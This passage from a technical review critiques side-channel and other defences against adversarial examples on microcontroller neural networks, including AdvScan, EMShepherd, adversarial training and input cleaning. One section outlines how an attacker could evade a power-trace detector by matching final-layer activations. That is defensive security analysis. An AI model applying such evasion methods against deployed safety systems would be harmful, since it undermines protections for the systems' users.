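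Paul and Zuzak also don't say whether they counted attacks that failed to fool the network, and they give no success rates. Many of their settings are too weak to fool a network reliably. At ε = 0.1, FGSM fooled Shah and colleagues' digit network only 24.5% of the time, and the settings here go down to 0.01. Carlini-Wagner with a fixed c can also fail on images that need a larger c. When an attack fails, the network still classifies the image correctly, and in a later experiment AdvScan did not flag such images. Counting them as attacks would have added thousands of misses, so Paul and Zuzak presumably kept only the successful examples.

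### Which t-test did AdvScan use?

The formula in the paper is the standard one-sample t-test. Applied to a list of n clean similarities with standard deviation s, it gives

t = (mean of clean similarities − new similarity) / (s / √n)

This tests whether the new value could be the true average of clean similarities. A longer list gives a more precise estimate of that average, so the test becomes stricter as n grows. With 100 values, a p-value below 10⁻⁵ requires t to be above about 4.66 or below about −4.66. The denominator is s/10, so the test would flag any input whose similarity is more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the mean.

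If clean similarities follow a normal distribution, about 64% of them lie more than 0.47 standard deviations from the mean, so the test would flag nearly two thirds of clean inputs. It would raise about 4,100 false alarms on the 6,400 clean inputs implied by the design above.

The defender needs to know whether one new value belongs with the others, and the formula for that is

t = (new similarity − mean of clean similarities) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

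Collecting more traces barely changes this denominator, because individual traces still vary just as much. The test flags an input only when its similarity is about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, which should happen to one clean input in 100,000.

Suppose clean similarities average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The printed test would accept only values between about 0.891 and 0.909, while the test for a new value would accept anything from 0.806 to 0.994. An adversarial example with a similarity of 0.85 would fail the printed test but pass the other.

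Since Paul and Zuzak saw no false alarms, they probably ran something other than the printed test on their list of 100. They stress that AdvScan needs only one measurement, so they may have set n to 1 while taking s from the clean traces, which would be very close to the correct test. But the formula affects the misses as much as the false alarms, and a reader can't tell which test produced the 40 without the code or the similarity values.

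Even the correct test assumes a normal distribution, which 100 traces can't verify far from the mean. Paul and Zuzak used a Shapiro-Wilk test to look for departures from normality and found none in samples of 60 or more. This is weak evidence about values 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, because a sample of 100 would almost never contain one. The absence of false alarms is better evidence, but 6,400 clean inputs without one would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or around 50 false alarms an hour for a camera classifying 30 frames a second.

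### Can the chip's own converter see the signal?

AdvScan filters for a signal at 26.25 MHz. An analogue-to-digital converter has to take more than two samples per cycle to represent a frequency without ambiguity, which here means more than 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million, while the converters inside the two microcontrollers take only 5.14 million and 5.33 million.

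A signal that is too fast for a converter shows up at a lower frequency, as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. At 5.14 million samples a second, a 26.25 MHz signal would appear at about 0.55 MHz, and at 5.33 million it would appear at about 0.40 MHz. A defender could filter there instead if the converter's input circuit lets the signal through, but noise from many other frequencies would appear there too. Paul and Zuzak describe only the filter at 26.25 MHz.

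The recordings also cover different lengths of time. At the external converter's rate, 5,000 samples span 48 microseconds, or about 3,400 clock cycles at 72 MHz. That is a reasonable time for computing a final layer with 640 multiplications, the usual number in a CIFAR-10 ResNet of this family. On the chip's own converter, 5,000 samples span almost a millisecond, 20 times as long, so most of them would record activity other than the final layer.

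The paper doesn't state which converter recorded the 318,400 test traces. If it was the external converter, the detection results and the 2.6 ms latency come from two different systems, and nobody has shown that the on-chip version detects attacks.

It is also unclear what useful information the filter leaves in the external converter's recording. A 48-microsecond recording can't separate frequencies less than about 21 kHz apart, and the filter lets through a band only 20 kHz wide, so the 5,000 filtered samples are close to a single wave whose strength changes slowly. Correlation ignores overall strength, which leaves mainly the wave's timing. The timing may carry information about the image, but Paul and Zuzak don't explain how.

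### Attacks or ordinary mistakes?

AdvScan compares an image's power trace with the template for the class the network predicts. If the network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, AdvScan compares its trace with the dog template. It does the same for an unaltered image of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog. The paper doesn't test AdvScan on such unaltered, misclassified images, so it doesn't show whether the method detects attacks specifically or errors in general.

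The difference could be large. Costa and Pinto's int-8 CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.5% of clean images. If AdvScan flagged all of those, its false-positive rate would be 12.5%, although alarms for ordinary mistakes might still be useful. Paul and Zuzak report no false alarms, so either AdvScan accepts clean images that the network misclassifies or the test contained hardly any. They took the reference images from the training set, where networks make few mistakes, but don't say where the clean test images came from.

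Their experiment on the cause of the signal has a similar gap. They altered handwritten zeros so that the network read them as sixes, then measured how far the final-layer activations were from those of clean zeros. The altered digits were far away under all three attacks, but a genuine six would be too, because its output for "6" is high and its output for "0" is low. For power consumption, they correctly compared the altered digits with the template for six, but the clean digits plotted alongside are again zeros. Clean sixes would have shown how much of the anomaly comes from the attack.

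### Does ResNet-20 fit on the chip?

Paul and Zuzak describe all three networks as MLPerf Tiny models, but only the keyword DS-CNN matches the suite. ResNet-20 is larger than the suite's ResNet-8, and the suite has no handwritten-digit task. AdvScan's results also do not include the suite's visual wake words network.

ResNet-20 in its usual CIFAR-10 form appears too large for the STM32F303RC. It has about 270,000 parameters, which take roughly 270 kB in int-8, while the chip has 256 kB of flash for the whole program. AdvScan would also need a template for each class, and ten templates of 10 kB each add 100 kB. The STM32L562RE has 512 kB, enough for both the network and the templates. Removing weights or storing them in fewer bits could make the network fit on the smaller chip, but the paper gives neither the size of its models nor their precision.

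The reported inference time of 0.96 ms is even harder to explain. One pass through ResNet-20 takes about 41 million multiplications, and a Cortex-M4 can do at most two per clock cycle. At 72 MHz, the network therefore needs at least 280 ms, nearly 300 times the reported figure. Even the suite's smaller ResNet-8, with 12.5 million multiplications, needs at least 87 ms. If the chip ran at 26.25 MHz, as the filter suggests, both times would nearly triple.

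Paul and Zuzak give one inference time, 0.96 ms, without saying which network it describes. It may belong to the digit network, which could be small enough to run that fast. A longer inference time would not weaken the case for AdvScan, since an extra 1.65 ms matters less on top of 280 ms than on top of 1 ms. But the missing detail leaves it unclear exactly what ran on the STM32F303RC during the CIFAR-10 tests.

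### An attacker who knows about the detector

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who can see AdvScan's p-values and threshold. The attacker starts with a strong attack and weakens it step by step until AdvScan stops flagging it. For FGSM and PGD, the attacker lowers ε from 0.50 to 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and so on, and for Carlini-Wagner, lowers c in similar steps from 5.0. In all 500 trials of each attack, the network was giving the correct answer again by the time AdvScan stopped flagging the attack.

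This attacker never tries to change what the detector measures. Making a perturbation smaller moves the image back towards the original, and the network eventually classifies it correctly again. The steps are also coarse. Going from ε = 0.05 straight to 0.01 skips any value in between that might fool both the network and the detector. With Carlini-Wagner, the attack fails if c is small enough.

A better attack would use the fact that AdvScan sees only the final layer. Suppose that the attacker wants the network to classify a cat as a dog. Using the model's gradients, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the inputs to the final layer match those of a clean dog photograph:

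minimize ‖h(x + δ) − h(dog)‖²

Here h gives the numbers that enter the final layer, and δ must stay within the budget. If the match were exact, the chip would do the same final-layer arithmetic on the same numbers for both images, so that layer would draw the same power apart from noise, and the network would output "dog". The attacker does not need a model of the chip's power consumption to do this.

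It is an open question whether a small perturbation can get close enough on these networks. The attacker in Paul and Zuzak's scenario may own the model, and so could try it.

### EMShepherd: listening to the early layers

Changing currents also create electromagnetic fields, which a probe can pick up without touching the circuit. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) used such a probe to detect attacks on a neural network accelerator. The accelerator ran on a programmable chip at 150 MHz and could do up to 1,600 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, so it was far more powerful than a microcontroller.

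EMShepherd cuts each trace into segments that roughly follow the network's layers and converts each segment into a spectrogram. For every segment, a separate network classifies the original image from the electromagnetic signal alone. An autoencoder trained only on clean inputs then reconstructs the combined outputs, with a different autoencoder for each class the accelerator's model can predict. If the model classifies an altered image of a sandal as trousers but the signal still looks more like a sandal's, the reconstruction will be poor and EMShepherd will flag the image.

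Like AdvScan, EMShepherd needs no adversarial examples for training, although Paul and Zuzak describe it as a classifier trained to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones.

Ding and colleagues report PGD and Carlini-Wagner separately, which AdvScan does not. The table shows their detection rates at a false-positive rate of 10%, averaged over ten target classes of clothing images. For comparison, it includes four detectors that need access to the input or the model's activations.

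| Detector | What it examines | PGD L2 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd | Electromagnetic traces | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| MagNet | Input images | 86.0% | 67.8% |
| NIC | Activations | 54.2% | 81.8% |
| Feature squeezing | Input images | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| Kernel density | Activations | 53.9% | 57.6% |

Carlini-Wagner was easier to detect than PGD for every detector except MagNet. EMShepherd's three-point gap between the two attacks comes almost entirely from one target class. When the target was "coat", EMShepherd caught 67.4% of PGD examples and all the Carlini-Wagner ones. When the target was a T-shirt or shirt, it caught only 66% to 75% of examples from either attack. The clothing network often confuses these garments, so their clean traces overlap.

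The choice of norm affected detection more than the choice between PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Ding and colleagues report F1 scores, averaged over the ten classes, of 0.936 for PGD L2, 0.937 for Carlini-Wagner L2 and 0.964 for PGD L∞. They suggest that L∞ changes spread over the whole image and produce a signal unlike that of any class, while L2 changes gather around the object and produce a signal between those of the true class and the target. On CIFAR-10, they report only PGD with an L1 limit, with F1 scores from 0.821 to 0.906.

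Ding and colleagues report no FGSM detection rate for EMShepherd. In their one FGSM experiment, they trained the clothing network on FGSM examples until it classified them correctly, then treated those examples as harmless noisy inputs. EMShepherd flagged 5.1% of them, compared with 100% of the Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the same network. This suggests that EMShepherd responds mainly to a mismatch between the image and the prediction, and much less to the perturbation. If so, ordinary mistakes could also trigger it. The original network misclassified 8.8% of clean images, and a 10% false-positive rate could include nearly all of them.

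The two studies disagree about which layers reveal the most. Ding and colleagues could guess an image's class with up to 70% accuracy from segments of the first layer, but several segments from later in the network did no better than chance (10%). They left out the last layers, while Paul and Zuzak found the final layer the most revealing. The hardware may explain this, because the accelerator processes its small last layers many operations at a time, whereas a microcontroller processes them almost one operation at a time. The choice of measure could also matter, since Ding and colleagues measured how well the trace reveals the class, and Paul and Zuzak measured how abnormal a single attacked image looked.

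A detector that reads the early layers is harder to evade, even for an attacker who knows about it. To make the first layer's activations match those of a clean dog photograph, the attacker would need an input very close to that photograph. Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that evading the detector is extremely hard because electromagnetic signals depend on the computation in complicated ways, but they did not test this with an attack. That complexity would give little protection to a detector that read only the final layer, since an attacker could match the activations there without having to model the signals.

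EMShepherd's measurements also show that a lower sampling rate can reduce accuracy, which matters for AdvScan's slow on-chip converters. At two billion samples a second, the class could be identified from the first segment 65% of the time. At one billion, which is still more than six samples per clock cycle, accuracy fell to 32%. AdvScan's converters take about one sample for every five cycles of the signal they are meant to measure. In exchange for faster sampling, EMShepherd needs an oscilloscope and a computer with a graphics card, and takes 169 ms to reach a decision after the network has finished.

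### Counting events inside the processor

Many larger processors have hardware performance counters that can count cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. *AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) uses these counts to detect adversarial inputs to a model that returns only its predicted class. It describes the counts with a Gaussian mixture model, which combines several bell curves.

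Later papers quote a single success rate for the method without breaking it down by attack, so they don't show whether FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner is hardest to detect. Bouhlal and Brust's *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* gives a rate of up to 99.25% from cache misses, while Paul and Zuzak list 98.74%.

Hardware performance counters are less sensitive than power traces because they register a difference only if the data changes which instructions the processor runs or which memory it uses. A program that multiplies every activation, including the zeros, does the same work for every image, so its counts should differ only by noise. The power trace can still differ because the bits being processed differ. This limitation of counters may be why their results vary so much between systems. Bouhlal and Brust cite a 2020 study of FGSM with ε = 0.01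 in which some counters shifted by about 1%, but too inconsistently to be useful. The best signal from *AdvHunter* would not exist on a Cortex-M4, because the processor has no built-in cache.

Simply reading a device's power meter didn't reveal attacks either when Bouhlal and Brust tested it. They ran a network that finds ships in satellite images on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small but powerful computer, and logged power, temperature and processor load every 10 ms. A classifier trained on these logs to separate 10,000 clean images from 10,000 attacked ones had an AUC of 0.493 for FGSM and 0.489 for PGD, no better than guessing. Simple measurements of the images themselves, such as their frequency content, gave an AUC of 1.000 for both attacks.

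Bouhlal and Brust blame the background activity of the Jetson's operating system and the weakness of the signal. Their sampling rate probably matters as well, since they took one reading every 10 ms and AdvScan's external converter takes about a million samples in that time. A microcontroller that runs a single program has far less background activity to hide the signal, but the defender still needs a converter fast enough to record it.

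## Defences that retrain the model or clean the input

Training a network on PGD examples is the best-supported defence for the MLPerf Tiny image networks. It takes no extra memory or computing time on the device but makes the network less accurate on clean images. Filtering the image first did better in many of Costa and Pinto's tests, though only against attackers who did not know about the filter.

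### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way the budget allows:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct class. For each batch of images, the training program first holds the weights fixed and runs an attack to approximate the maximum. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. They argued that this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss if the attack comes close to the worst perturbation.

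The earlier model with three input values has weights (4, −2, 1) and a margin of 0.42. Suppose training could instead produce a model with weights (3, 0, 0) and a margin of 0.30. The first model is better on clean inputs, but with ε = 0.08, an attacker can lower its margin by 7 × 0.08 = 0.56, to −0.14. The same attacker can lower the second model's margin by only 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, to 0.06. Adversarial training would therefore produce the second model, even though its clean margin is smaller.

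### Why FGSM can be too weak for training

FGSM is a tempting choice for the inner attack because it needs only one gradient. Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255:

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

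The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, so it had probably learned to recognize the FGSM pattern. It had no protection against PGD. A network can also learn a loss surface that bends so sharply that FGSM steps over the errors. This happened in the earlier one-variable example, where FGSM left the margin unchanged, so training would have had nothing to correct.

Single-step training became usable in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter found that starting FGSM from a random point in the box could produce a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as one trained with PGD. But training sometimes led to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD quickly fell to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stayed high. The researchers suggested testing a few images with PGD during training and stopping when that accuracy drops. Some newer methods penalize gradients that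 change direction within the box.

The saving in computation matters less for TinyML. Ten-step PGD makes each training step take about 11 times as much computation, but the networks are small and are trained on an ordinary computer.

### PGD training against Carlini-Wagner

Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD steps on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, keeping the L∞ budget at 8/255. Accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% under ordinary PGD, so changing the loss did not strengthen the attack. The original Carlini-Wagner attack, which sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, should still fool the network on almost every image.

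Changing the norm could help the attacker more. For the two linear models above, the smallest changes that cause an error are:

| Model | L∞ | L2 | One value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (4, −2, 1), margin 0.42 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| Weights (3, 0, 0), margin 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Training against L∞ changes raised the L∞ distance by two thirds but the L2 distance by only 9%, and it made attacks that change a single value slightly easier.

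On real networks, the benefit in L2 can be much larger. Costa and Pinto did not run Carlini-Wagner L2 on their defended models, but they ran DeepFool, which also looks for a small L2 change. After PGD training in L∞, the average change DeepFool made rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10, from 0.22 to 2.80 on visual wake words and from 0.80 to 1.73 on coffee plants.

### Four training defences on small networks

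Costa and Pinto retrained each floating-point network and then quantized it to int-16 and int-8. They compared four defences:

- Defensive distillation, with a temperature of 20.
- PGD training, with a budget of 0.008, or about two brightness levels, and ten steps.
- Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other networks.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training, which uses PGD examples and also penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images.

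PGD training lowered the floating-point network's clean accuracy from 88.3% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 78.7% on visual wake words. The int-8 networks lost about as much:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Visual wake words | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Distillation | 82.6% | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| PGD training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble training | 85.6% | 74.8% | 97.4% |
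| Sinkhorn training | 81.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% |

MLPerf Tiny's quality targets are 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on visual wake words, and both PGD-trained networks would miss them. Adversarial examples may not account for all of the lost accuracy, because distillation uses none and still lowered accuracy on visual wake words by eight points. A better training schedule might therefore recover some of it.

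The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, in the order float / int-16 / int-8. The first three attacks are transferred from the floating-point network, while the others attack each version directly.

| Attack | None | Distillation | PGD training | Ensemble | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6 / 46.1 / 78.4% | 8.6 / 47.4 / 75.8% | 11.0 / 37.2 / 43.4% | 9.5 / 50.1 / 77.4% | 10.9 / 44.3 / 45.8% |
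| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0 / 0.3 / 5.6% | 0 / 0.5 / 5.0% | 2.0 / 3.5 / 18.0% | 0 / 1.0 / 4.0% | 3.5 / 7.5 / 19.0% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 / 8.0 / 9.8% | 65.1 / 65.2 / 65.7% | 69.3 / 70.7 / 73.2% | 5.3 / 6.2 / 8.2% | 67.1 / 69.6 / 72.3% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3 / 46.6 / 67.8% | 50.0 / 50.0 / 80.0% | 63.5 / 44.5 / 54.0% | 40.0 / 34.0 / 40.0% | 61.6 / 48.0 / 47.5% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1 / 16.4 / 82.3% | 71.0 / 72.5 / 85.5% | 66.0 / 72.0 / 79.0% | 6.5 / 19.0 / 66.0% | 63.4 / 67.9 / 73.6% |
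| Boundary | 7.7 / 8.0 / 6.5% | 4.5 / 5.5 / 80.0% | 18.5 / 17.5 / 79.5% | 8.5 / 8.5 / 83.5% | 20.4 / 18.6 / 17.3% |
| GeoDA | 11.0 / 22.0 / 13.0% | 5.0 / 7.0 / 3.0% | 13.0 / 13.0 / 13.0% | 1.0 / 0 / 3.0% | 4.0 / 7.0 / 10.0% |

For visual wake words, the results were:

| Attack | None | Distillation | PGD training | Ensemble | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.5 / 49.9 / 69.9% | 14.3 / 70.2 / 78.1% | 14.6 / 41.8 / 43.6% | 24.4 / 66.1 / 70.4% | 16.7 / 24.9 / 28.3% |
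| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0 / 1.7 / 3.3% | 0 / 1.0 / 4.5% | 25.4 / 36.4 / 42.6% | 0 / 1.0 / 0.5% | 28.7 / 34.1 / 37.3% |
| AutoAttack | 1.3 / 1.8 / 2.2% | 68.4 / 69.2 / 69.7% | 78.9 / 81.0 / 81.4% | 0 / 1.5 / 2.3% | 76.8 / 78.3 / 78.3% |
| Square, L2 | 45.3 / 42.8 / 64.6% | 54.5 / 58.0 / 88.5% | 76.0 / 78.5 / 83.5% | 21.5 / 20.5 / 42.5% | 69.6 / 71.2 / 74.2% |
| Square, L∞ | 37.6 / 40.8 / 86.0% | 79.5 / 82.0 / 87.0% | 81.0 / 85.0 / 88.0% | 2.0 / 13.5 / 36.5% | 79.6 / 81.2 / 85.0% |

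Some of these figures are higher than the same network's clean accuracy, probably because the attacks used a different sample of images. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

PGD and Sinkhorn training made the networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised int-8 accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 73.2%, with an attack budget of 0.004, half the training budget. On coffee plants, where AutoAttack's budget was slightly above the training budget, int-8 accuracy rose from 9.5% to 76.9%. But all these budgets are small: the usual 8/255 is almost eight times the AutoAttack budget on CIFAR-10, and Costa and Pinto report no tests of the defended networks at that size. They chose each defence's settings by its robustness to PGD but did not publish those results, and they report no FGSM tests.

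Carlini-Wagner L∞ still succeeded on most images because it had no limit on how much it could change a pixel. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the largest pixel change averaged 0.02, two and a half times the size used in training.

Distillation probably gives little real protection, although it looks nearly as good as PGD training under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.09, compared with 0.08 without the defence. On the other two datasets, the distance was shorter with the defence than without it. If the nearest errors are not much further away, AutoAttack should have found nearly as many as it did on the undefended network. Distillation inflates the logits, which can flatten the gradients that AutoAttack relies on.

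Ensemble training barely helped against the transferred attacks, even though it is designed to resist them. Costa and Pinto suggest that it would work better with stronger attacks during training.

### Why some int-8 results look worse after training

PGD training lowered the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under DeepFool from 78.4% to 43.4%. This happened because DeepFool had to make larger changes to fool the floating-point version, not because the defence made the network weaker. The typical change per value rose from 0.4 to 1.9 brightness levels. As Costa and Pinto explain, larger changes survive rounding more often, so more of the attacks carried over to int-8.

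The int-16 network did worse against the Square L2 attack after PGD training, but the attack seems to have exceeded its limit. The average change to the images had an L2 norm of 7.87, while the listed budget was 1.

A few results seem to overstate robustness. The Boundary Attack left the ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 network with 8.5% accuracy in floating point and 83.5% in int-8. AutoAttack reduced the int-8 network's accuracy to 8.2%, so the Boundary Attack had missed nearby inputs that the network misclassifies.

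### Does robustness survive quantization?

Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works in floating point also works after quantization. Their AutoAttack results for the PGD-trained networks support this at 8 and 16 bits. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to quantization errors, and that adversarial training cannot be applied directly to quantized models. The number of bits may explain the difference, since according to Costa and Pinto the earlier problem appeared below five bits.

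*Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that ordinary quantization made even undefended networks more vulnerable, although their clean accuracy did not fall at five bits or more. A small change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers until it is larger than a rounding step. A change that grows by half at each of eight layers ends up about 26 times as large, while one that shrinks by a tenth at each layer ends up at less than half its original size.

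The proposed fix is to limit, during training, how much the network can amplify a perturbation, so that rounding is more likely to remove it. Engineers can combine this with adversarial training. Costa and Pinto did not test the fix, so its value for TensorFlow Lite Micro models is unknown.

### Cleaning the input

Feature squeezing can also clean the input. The device squeezes the image and runs the network once on the result, without comparing the prediction with the one for the original image. Costa and Pinto rounded CIFAR-10 images to four bits per colour and smoothed them with a window of two pixels. For the other datasets they kept eight bits and used a window of six pixels for visual wake words and two for coffee plants.

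Their other cleaner, PixelDefend, uses a generative network trained on normal images. It replaces pixel values with nearby values to which the network assigns a higher probability. They tested it only on CIFAR-10 because larger images needed too much hardware.

The table gives accuracy after cleaning, again for float / int-16 / int-8:

| Attack | Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Squeezing, visual wake words | Squeezing, coffee plants |
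|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 / 83.6 / 83.0% | 84.8 / 85.1 / 84.9% | 97.0 / 96.9 / 96.6% | 96.8 / 97.0 / 96.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.4 / 81.3 / 81.1% | 77.2 / 77.4 / 83.2% | 97.0 / 97.0 / 96.9% | 53.9 / 54.0 / 63.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 70.5 / 70.4 / 71.4% | 53.9 / 53.8 / 58.6% | 94.3 / 93.3 / 93.7% | 13.6 / 13.4 / 15.2% |
| AutoAttack | 70.1 / 70.7 / 70.6% | 39.4 / 39.6 / 55.2% | 95.6 / 94.8 / 95.3% | 9.6 / 9.6 / 14.4% |
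| Square, L2 | 69.4 / 71.0 / 73.8% | 65.3 / 66.4 / 71.7% | 93.4 / 92.0 / 94.0% | 50.5 / 53.0 / 68.8% |
| Square, L∞ | 76.3 / 78.0 / 80.4% | 75.8 / 76.6 / 81.2% | 96.0 / 96.2 / 95.8% | 77.2 / 69.0 / 82.4% |
| Boundary | 80.9 / 85.0 / 82.5% | 80.0 / 84.0 / 74.0% | – | 84.3 / 83.0 / 75.5% |
| GeoDA | 81.2 / 85.0 / 75.0% | 78.8 / 79.0 / 37.5% | – | 50.8 / 61.0 / 50.0% |

The visual wake words results are hard to trust. Smoothing apparently raised clean accuracy from 91.3% to 97.0%, even though it removes detail and the network had not been trained on smoothed images. Costa and Pinto do not explain the increase, which could come from a different network or a different set of test images.

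Cleaning the input removes only part of a perturbation, but that can be enough to restore the correct classification. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.42, and a perturbation lowers it by 0.45, to −0.03. A filter that removes 40% of the perturbation's effect but lowers the margin by 0.05 through lost detail leaves 0.42 − 0.05 − 0.27 = 0.10, so the network classifies the image correctly again. If the perturbation is twice as strong, the filtered margin is 0.42 − 0.05 − 0.54 = −0.17, and the image is still misclassified.

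This fits the results on coffee plants, where squeezing failed against the stronger L∞ attacks. The size of each change, typically about 1.9 brightness levels on coffee plants and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, explains the AutoAttack result better than the number of changed pixels does. Costa and Pinto attribute the failure to the number of changed pixels, because the coffee images are larger, but AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner L∞ also changed nearly every value of the CIFAR-10 images. The small smoothing window may also have been too weak for the larger coffee images.

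A bigger weakness is that the attacker in these tests did not know about the cleaner. Costa and Pinto reused adversarial examples computed without it, arguing that cleaning makes gradients useless and so gives a false sense of security. That problem calls for a better attack. An attacker could run the cleaner when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing the gradient, as in a straight-through estimator. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in 2018 to defeat PixelDefend on CIFAR-10. The high accuracy in the table therefore shows protection against an attacker who is unaware of the cleaner. PGD training has stronger evidence of protection against attackers who know which defence is in use.

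### Very low-bit networks and Jacobian regularization

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics proposed a network that they say gains robustness from quantization itself. Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, link this to Jacobian regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

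total loss = L + λ‖J‖²

J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each input value, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the entries are small everywhere near an image, a small perturbation cannot change the logits much.

Suppose a cat logit has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and a dog logit has the opposite gradient. The margin then has the same weights as before, (4, −2, 1), and the penalty is 2 × (4 + 1 + 0.25) = 10.5. Halving every gradient entry cuts the penalty to about 2.6. If the clean margin stays at 0.42, the smallest L2 change that causes an error doubles from 0.092 to 0.183. If the margin also halves, that smallest change stays at 0.092.

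Ayaz and colleagues do not add this penalty themselves. They argue that QKeras, a library for training quantized networks, applies it implicitly because each layer's Jacobian appears in the gradient calculation. But ordinary training also computes gradients with these Jacobians, and computing them does not make them smaller. By their argument, the floating-point network should be protected too, yet they describe it as undefended. Their other explanation, that noise added during quantized training makes the network less sensitive, is more plausible, but resisting random noise is much easier than resisting a chosen perturbation.

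Their network has 998,824 parameters and stores weights with only three possible values. Training quantizes a growing share of the weights, starting with those that lose least. The table compares it with the MLPerf Tiny networks:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MLPerf Tiny ResNet | 85.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-valued | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
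| House numbers | MLPerf Tiny ResNet | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| House numbers | Three-valued | 95.5% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 97.3% |
| Speech Commands | MLPerf Tiny DS-CNN | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Speech Commands | Three-valued | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the three-valued network also lost only 5.6 points under Carlini-Wagner L2. The attack ran for only ten iterations, so most of its searches probably did not finish.

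These attacks were too weak to measure robustness. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.6 in the L1 norm, which sums all the changes, so they could change each pixel of a 32×32 greyscale image by only about 0.15 of a brightness level on average. Square Attack's budget of 0.6 in the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel, was large enough to turn every pixel the same mid-grey. Every image would then look identical, so no network could classify more than about 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Both networks still classified over 65% correctly under Square Attack, so it must have missed errors.

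The DS-CNN result is also suspicious because four very different attacks all left the model with about 15% accuracy. A shared problem, such as test inputs on the wrong scale, would explain this more easily than four equally strong attacks.

Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison on full test sets, with stronger FGSM and PGD attacks. This time the MLPerf Tiny ResNet generally did better than the three-valued network on CIFAR-10, on both clean and attacked images. Without distillation, the three-valued network beat the ResNet on house numbers under FGSM, PGD and Square Attack, but not under the other attacks. It still did better than the DS-CNN on speech.

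The newer tests also had limits. Square Attack ran for only ten iterations, compared with up to 5,000 queries in AutoAttack. In the tests of different attack strengths, PGD took seven steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel at most 14/255 from its starting point, even when the budget was 32/255.

Neither paper rules out gradient masking. Both sensibly include attacks that need no gradients, but those attacks were too weak or ran for too few iterations to settle the question. Two better tests would be transferring PGD examples from an ordinary network and raising the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to chance.

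### Are tiny networks too small to be robust?

A robust network must classify every point in a box around each image correctly, while an ordinary network only has to classify the image. A boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these boxes, so a robust network may need a more complicated boundary, which can take more parameters.

Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest handwritten-digit networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they compared the wide network above with one a tenth as wide. After PGD training, the extra width mainly improved clean accuracy, which was 87.3% for the wide network and 79.4% for the narrow one. Accuracy under PGD was 45.8% for the wide network and 43.7% for the narrow one.

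Even the narrow network had roughly half a million parameters, about six times as many as the MLPerf Tiny ResNet-8. Costa and Pinto's results show that ResNet-8 has enough capacity to resist changes of about one brightness level. There appears to be no published test of ResNet-8 after PGD training at 8/255, and it would probably lose more than the six points of clean accuracy it lost with the smaller budget. Training several widths of ResNet-8 at 8/255, then testing each with AutoAttack, would measure the effect of capacity directly.

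### What the defences cost on the device

| Defence | Memory | Work for each image |
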